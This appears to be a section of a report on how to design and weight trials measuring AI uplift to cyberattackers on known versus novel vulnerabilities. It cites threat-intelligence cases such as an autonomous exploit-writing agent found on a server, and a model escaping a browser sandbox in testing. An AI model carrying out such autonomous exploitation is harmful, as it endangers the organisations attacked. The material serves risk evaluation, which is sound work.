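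Recording progress during the search can supply some of the missing information. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best guess at regular intervals during tasks that lasted up to 13 hours. Participants in a discovery trial could record every hour which part of the program they suspect. These records would show when each group first suspected the right code.

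## How the task mix changes conclusions about criminals and sophisticated attackers

How much an attacker gains from AI depends on the uplift AI gives on each task and how much of the attacker's work involves that task. Criminals and spies could get the same uplift on each task but benefit by very different amounts, because they may divide their work differently between known and novel vulnerabilities. Even precise estimates of uplift on both tasks therefore aren't enough to show which attackers gain most.

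### Who exploits known and novel vulnerabilities

The most recent counts, from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), show that attackers had exploited 141 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that the monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18, with zero-days rising from 8 to 11 a month. By subtraction, n-days rose from two or three a month to about seven.

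GTIG's researchers think it is "possible" that attackers find it easier or more efficient to use AI on patches, advisories and proofs of concept than to discover new flaws, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The counts fit this view but don't establish it. Monthly disclosures doubled between January and August, so attackers had many more known flaws to choose from whether or not they used AI. The rise in zero-days is also uneven, with 22 in August and an average of about 9 in the other seven months.

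Zero-days made up about 70% of GTIG's count in 2025 and a little over 60% in 2026. GTIG counts each vulnerability once, however many times attackers use it, so these figures don't mean that most attacks use zero-days. A known flaw behind ten thousand break-ins counts the same as a zero-day that spies used against one ministry. The count also leaves out attacks on vulnerabilities disclosed in earlier years, such as the one in Log4j.

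VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, counted 884 in 2025, and attackers had used nearly a third of them by the day of disclosure, according to longform.social. That puts the zero-day share at no more than about a third, compared with about 70% in another source for the same year.

Google could link only some zero-days to attackers. For 2025, Charrier and colleagues attributed 9 of the 90 to financially motivated groups, up from 5 the year before, and at least 10 to Chinese espionage groups. For the first time since it began keeping track, Google linked more zero-days to companies that sell surveillance tools than to all traditional state espionage groups combined. These companies' customers can use a zero-day without being able to find one.

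Nine zero-days is a small number for all the world's criminals, most of whom probably rely on known flaws, stolen passwords and deception. But state groups use known flaws too. Charrier and colleagues found that several Chinese groups often begin exploiting the same flaw soon after its disclosure, which suggests they share exploits.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a case that further weakens the division between criminals who use known flaws and states that use novel ones. Established criminal groups were reportedly preparing a mass attack with a zero-day in a popular tool for administering computers. The flaw let somebody with a valid password skip the second login check. GTIG told the vendor about the flaw, possibly before the criminals had used it.

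GTIG has "high confidence" that AI helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which are typical of AI-written code. This is better evidence that AI wrote the exploit than that it found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and asked a model for the code. GTIG also argues that the flaw, a mistaken assumption in the software's logic, is a kind that language models are good at noticing.

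These criminals were experienced. The Next Web quotes Google's description of a group with "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation". Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can help an unskilled person find a zero-day.

The same GTIG report describes how APT45, a North Korean state group, used AI on known flaws, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse CVE entries and check proofs of concept. Other attackers experimented with giving a model a collection of more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports to help it look for new flaws.

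The main finding of GTIG's latest report, published on 16 November 2026, is a system called exploit_agent that GTIG discovered on an exposed server (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The system compared popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it, all without human help. GTIG suggests that attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for zero-days because a patch limits how much the AI has to examine.

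Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes the November case as automated "discovery" as well as exploitation. But the system started from patches, so it was working on known vulnerabilities. SecurityBrief Asia reported that, as of September, GTIG had not seen attackers fully automate zero-day exploitation against real targets. The November case doesn't show that they have done so since.

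A single flaw can also involve both tasks at different stages of its use. Attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a print management program, as zero-days in late August 2026. Riley reports that researchers had used AI to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably used AI-built exploits reached hundreds of organisations. The first attackers had to find or buy the flaws, but the later ones could start from published information.

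### Weighting the two tasks

An attacker's summary uplift is an average of the uplifts on the two tasks, weighted by how often the attacker attempts each one:

summary uplift = (known share × known uplift) + (novel share × novel uplift)

The shares add up to 100%. They should be shares of attempts, because a trial measures the gain in success per attempt. A team might spend 80% of its time searching for new flaws and still use known ones in most of its attacks.

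Suppose that AI gives novices 30 percentage points of uplift on known flaws and 2 on novel ones, and gives experts 5 on known flaws and 20 on novel ones. If *k* is the known share, the two summaries are:

novices: 30*k* + 2(1 − *k*)

experts: 5*k* + 20(1 − *k*)

The apparent gains for novices and experts are equal when 28*k* + 2 = 20 − 15*k*, where *k* is the share of tasks that use known vulnerabilities. This gives *k* = 18 ÷ 43, or about 42%. Novices appear to gain more than experts when the share is higher than that, and less when it is lower.

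| Share of attempts on known flaws | Novices' summary uplift | Experts' summary uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 points | 20 points |
| 25% | 9 points | 16 points |
| 42% | 14 points | 14 points |
| 50% | 16 points | 13 points |
| 90% | 27 points | 7 points |

If we weight the tasks by GTIG's 2025 count, in which about 30% of the exploited flaws were n-days, experts gain more from AI, about 16 points compared with 10 for novices. If we use VulnCheck's count, in which about two-thirds were n-days, novices gain more, about 21 points compared with 10 for experts. The AI and the participants' results are the same in both calculations. Neither count is a good source of weights, since both count flaws instead of attempts.

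When organisers report one average for all of a trial's tasks, they weight known and novel tasks by the number of each, perhaps without noticing. In a trial with ten known tasks and two novel ones, known tasks get 83% of the weight, and novices appear to gain 25 points while experts gain 8. The organisers may have included ten known tasks only because they were easier to prepare. They should report uplift on known and novel tasks separately so that readers can apply their own weights.

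The comparisons so far use the same task mix for both groups, so they show who would gain more if novices and experts did the same work. Comparing gains from the work they actually do requires separate weights for each group. If 95% of novices' attempts and 40% of experts' attempts involve known flaws, the summary uplifts are about 29 points for novices and 14 for experts.

Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that attackers exploited only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. If trial organisers chose at random from the CVE catalogue, nearly all their tasks based on known vulnerabilities would use flaws that no attacker is known to have used. Choosing from the exploited flaws would represent attacks better, though a larger share of them have public exploits that the control group could use.

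### From uplift to harm

Summary uplift says nothing about how many attackers there are, how often they attack or what each success costs the victims. Quantitative models of cyber risk include these factors. A simple model calculates the following for each task and adds the results:

extra harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × uplift × harm per success

The next table keeps the invented uplifts and each group's own mix. The other figures are also invented.

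| | Novice criminals | Expert attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 1,000 | 50 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 19 known, 1 novel | 4 known, 6 novel |
| Extra successes because of AI | 5,720 | 70 |
| Harm per success | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Extra harm | $114 million | $140 million |

AI gives the novices about 80 times as many extra successes as the experts, but the experts cause more extra harm. The novices would cause more if an expert's success cost victims less than about $1.6 million.

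Nobody knows the harm per success very precisely, especially for espionage, where the loss may be a state secret. If it is between $500,000 and $10 million for experts, their extra harm is between $35 million and $700 million. Risk modellers often handle this uncertainty by entering a range for each quantity, drawing thousands of random combinations and reporting how often each result occurs. In this example, a larger trial would do little to settle which group is more dangerous, because most of the uncertainty comes from the harm figure.

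The model also assumes that attackers work independently, but they can copy, share and sell exploits. Suppose that AI raises each expert's chance of finding a particular flaw from 10% to 30%, a gain of 20 points. If three experts search for it and share what they find, the group's chance of getting it rises from 27% to 66%, a gain of 39 points. If 50 experts do the same, their chance is already over 99% without AI, so the gain is almost zero.

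Extra successes don't always mean extra victims either. The exploit_agent server held scripts for removing back doors that rival attackers had left on hacked websites, so several attackers were evidently breaking into the same sites. If AI helps a criminal break into a server that another has already robbed, the extra harm may be small.

Other effects make the model's estimate too low. An uplift trial fixes the number of participants and tasks, but outside the trial AI may persuade more people to attack or let each attacker make more attempts. Suppose that novices succeed on 10% of known flaws without AI and 40% with it, and that AI attracts another 1,000 novices. At 19 attempts each, the newcomers would add 7,600 successes on known flaws, more than the 5,720 that AI adds for the original novices. The newcomers' full 40% success rate counts, rather than the uplift of 30 percentage points,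 because they would not have attacked without AI.

The price of AI is unlikely to deter many criminals. Help Net Security reports that criminals sell stolen or unrestricted access to AI models for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). But access doesn't guarantee a working exploit. After the PHP fixes of October 2026, hundreds of non-working proofs of concept appeared online. A novice who can't tell a genuine exploit from a fake may waste days on fakes. This is a reason to let trial participants search the real web when the task involves a published flaw.

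### Why novices cannot stand in for sophisticated attackers

Novices' results may be a poor guide to experts', though organisers may be tempted to use them that way because novices are much easier to recruit. Novices may gain the most from AI on known flaws, since they have the most to learn and experts can often exploit these flaws without it. Experts may gain more on novel flaws if a person needs experience to choose a promising target, recognise an odd result and reject the AI's mistakes. In the invented example, the uplift on novel flaws is 2 points for novices and 20 points for experts.

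Sophisticated attackers may also benefit in ways that a success rate doesn't measure. Suppose AI cuts the time a skilled team needs to exploit a known flaw from a month to a week. A trial with a one-month limit would show no uplift, although the team could now build four times as many exploits a year. GTIG says that using AI gave APT45, a North Korean group, a larger stock of exploits than would have been practical otherwise. The group might well have been able to build any one of those exploits without AI.

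The number of attempts can matter far more than the success rate. If an expert team makes 10 attempts a year and AI raises its success rate from 60% to 65%, the team gains half a success a year. If AI also lets the team make 30 attempts, its successes rise from 6 to 19.5. A trial that gave each participant one attempt would measure the 5-point uplift but miss almost all of the benefit.

For such attackers, organisers should measure how many different working exploits a team produces in a fixed period, at what cost, and whether defenders would notice the attacks. GTIG found that the AI frameworks attackers now use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make the attackers easier to catch. A criminal who attacks thousands of websites may accept that risk, while a spy who wants to stay in a network for years may not. A trial that counted only whether a team took control of the machine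 would not measure this difference.

Experts working alone for a day would still be imperfect substitutes for a state team. A state can assign several specialists to a target for months, keep a library of past findings and build its own AI tools. It may also have information that ordinary participants lack. Charrier and colleagues describe Chinese hackers who stole intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code that could help them find new flaws. A trial could imitate this by giving expert participants a program's secret source code, but the vendor would have to agree.

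Novices represent only some criminals. The groups behind the May zero-day had already carried out successful mass attacks, so professional penetration testers would probably represent them better than novices would. A trial that aims to cover the main threats therefore needs novices, experienced professionals and specialists who have found and exploited new flaws before. Specialists are scarce, so each would probably have to work on many flaws.

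### What changes if AI makes discovery cheap

Attackers choose between known and novel vulnerabilities partly on cost, so the task mix can change as AI improves. Suppose a criminal can build an exploit for a known flaw for $2,000, close to what Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost, and earn $20,000 from systems whose owners haven't installed the patch. A zero-day would earn $65,000, because nobody has a patch, but costs $100,000 to find and exploit. The criminal would make $18,000 from the known flaw and lose $35,000 on the zero-day. If AI cuts the cost of the zero-day to $10,000, the criminal would make $55,000 from it and have good reason to switch.

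There are signs that discovering new vulnerabilities is getting easier, at least for those with the best models. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, 588 of which were previously unknown. This supports CyberScoop's account of that work, though the claim comes from the model's developer. Only vetted customers can use the model, so criminals may not have anything as good yet.

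When the task mix changes, the summary uplift can move in a misleading direction. Suppose AI improves until novices gain 25 points on novel flaws instead of 2, while their uplift on known flaws stays at 30. In response, novices reduce the known share of their attempts from 95% to 50%. Their summary uplift falls from 28.6 points to 27.5 because they have moved towards the task with the smaller uplift, even though AI now helps more with that task and no less with the other. If successful attacks on novel flaws do more damage, total harm could rise at the same time.

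Comparisons of models over time should therefore keep the task weights fixed, like the basket of goods in a price index. The summary uplift rises from 28.6 to 29.8 points with the old weights in both periods, and from 16 to 27.5 with the new weights. Both results correctly show an improvement, but its size differs so much that both are worth publishing. The change in attackers' behaviour should be estimated separately, using evidence from outside the uplift trial.

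Easier discovery can also increase the use of known flaws, because defenders search for vulnerabilities too, and the ones they disclose become n-days that attackers can exploit. Hacktron, an AI research agent, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. Greig reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more within seven days. Infosecurity Magazine notes that half of the vulnerabilities GTIG identified as probably AI-discovered allow an attacker to run code remotely, compared with 26% of others. GTIG thinks this is largely because researchers point their agents at important systems.

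It is unclear which effect will be larger. If defenders find most flaws first and their customers patch quickly, both tasks may become less useful to attackers. If customers instead patch slowly, attackers will have a growing supply of known flaws and less reason to search for their own. GTIG calls the exploitation of AI-discovered flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

### What developers' thresholds would require

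Some AI developers set capability thresholds at which they will apply stronger safeguards. These thresholds differ in whether they cover known or novel flaws, and whether the model works alone or a person uses it. A trial can therefore provide good evidence about one company's threshold but almost none about another's.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is at the "High" level in cybersecurity if it can either develop working zero-day exploits, usable over a network, against well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at this level. Organisers could test the first condition without human participants, because it is about what the model can do. The second is about assistance, so the most direct test would be an uplift trial in which skilled people attack realistic networks while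 defenders try to detect them.

OpenAI's "Critical" level also has two alternative conditions. The first is that a model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Both describe a model working alone, so an uplift trial would not show whether a model meets them. Success on tasks with known flaws would not satisfy the first condition, however many tasks were used.

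OpenAI also tested Astra on known flaws, but its results on new flaws bear more directly on that condition. According to Cybersecurity360's *Zero-day, exploit e sandbox*, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and combined them into working attacks. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and in the operating system test it turned an ordinary user's access into full control. Two targets alone would be weak evidence for "many" systems, though OpenAI may have considered others.

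The threshold in Amazon's framework, as published in February 2025, is a material improvement, beyond what public tools offer, in a moderately skilled person's ability to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Amazon's example is somebody with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking. A suitable trial would recruit people at that level rather than complete beginners or elite researchers, give the control group the usual public tools, and test everyone on unpublished flaws.

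Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to uplift in high-impact cyberattacks large enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. It is not limited to one kind of vulnerability or one attacker skill level. An evaluator would need to estimate uplift for several types of attacker on both known and novel vulnerabilities, as well as how many attackers there are, how often they attack and how much damage they do.

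| Threshold | Most relevant task | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (exploits) | Novel flaws in well-defended systems | None |
| OpenAI, High (assistance) | Long, stealthy intrusions, with known or novel flaws | Skilled attackers, with and without AI |
| OpenAI, Critical | Novel flaws in many hardened systems, or complete attacks with new strategies | None |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Discovering and exploiting novel flaws | Moderately skilled people, with and without AI |
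| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Known and novel flaws, weighted by harm | Several skill levels, with and without AI |

Amazon and Google DeepMind may have changed their wording since 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. Organisers who want a trial to inform a company's decision should therefore ask, before choosing the tasks, which version of its framework the company will apply.

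A model that gave novices 30 points of uplift on known flaws but didn't help anyone find new ones would meet neither Amazon's threshold nor the zero-day conditions in OpenAI's framework. It could still cross Google DeepMind's threshold if enough novices used it and each success did enough damage. A model that helped only a few experts find zero-days might also cross Google DeepMind's threshold, but not Amazon's, because moderately skilled people couldn't use it well enough.
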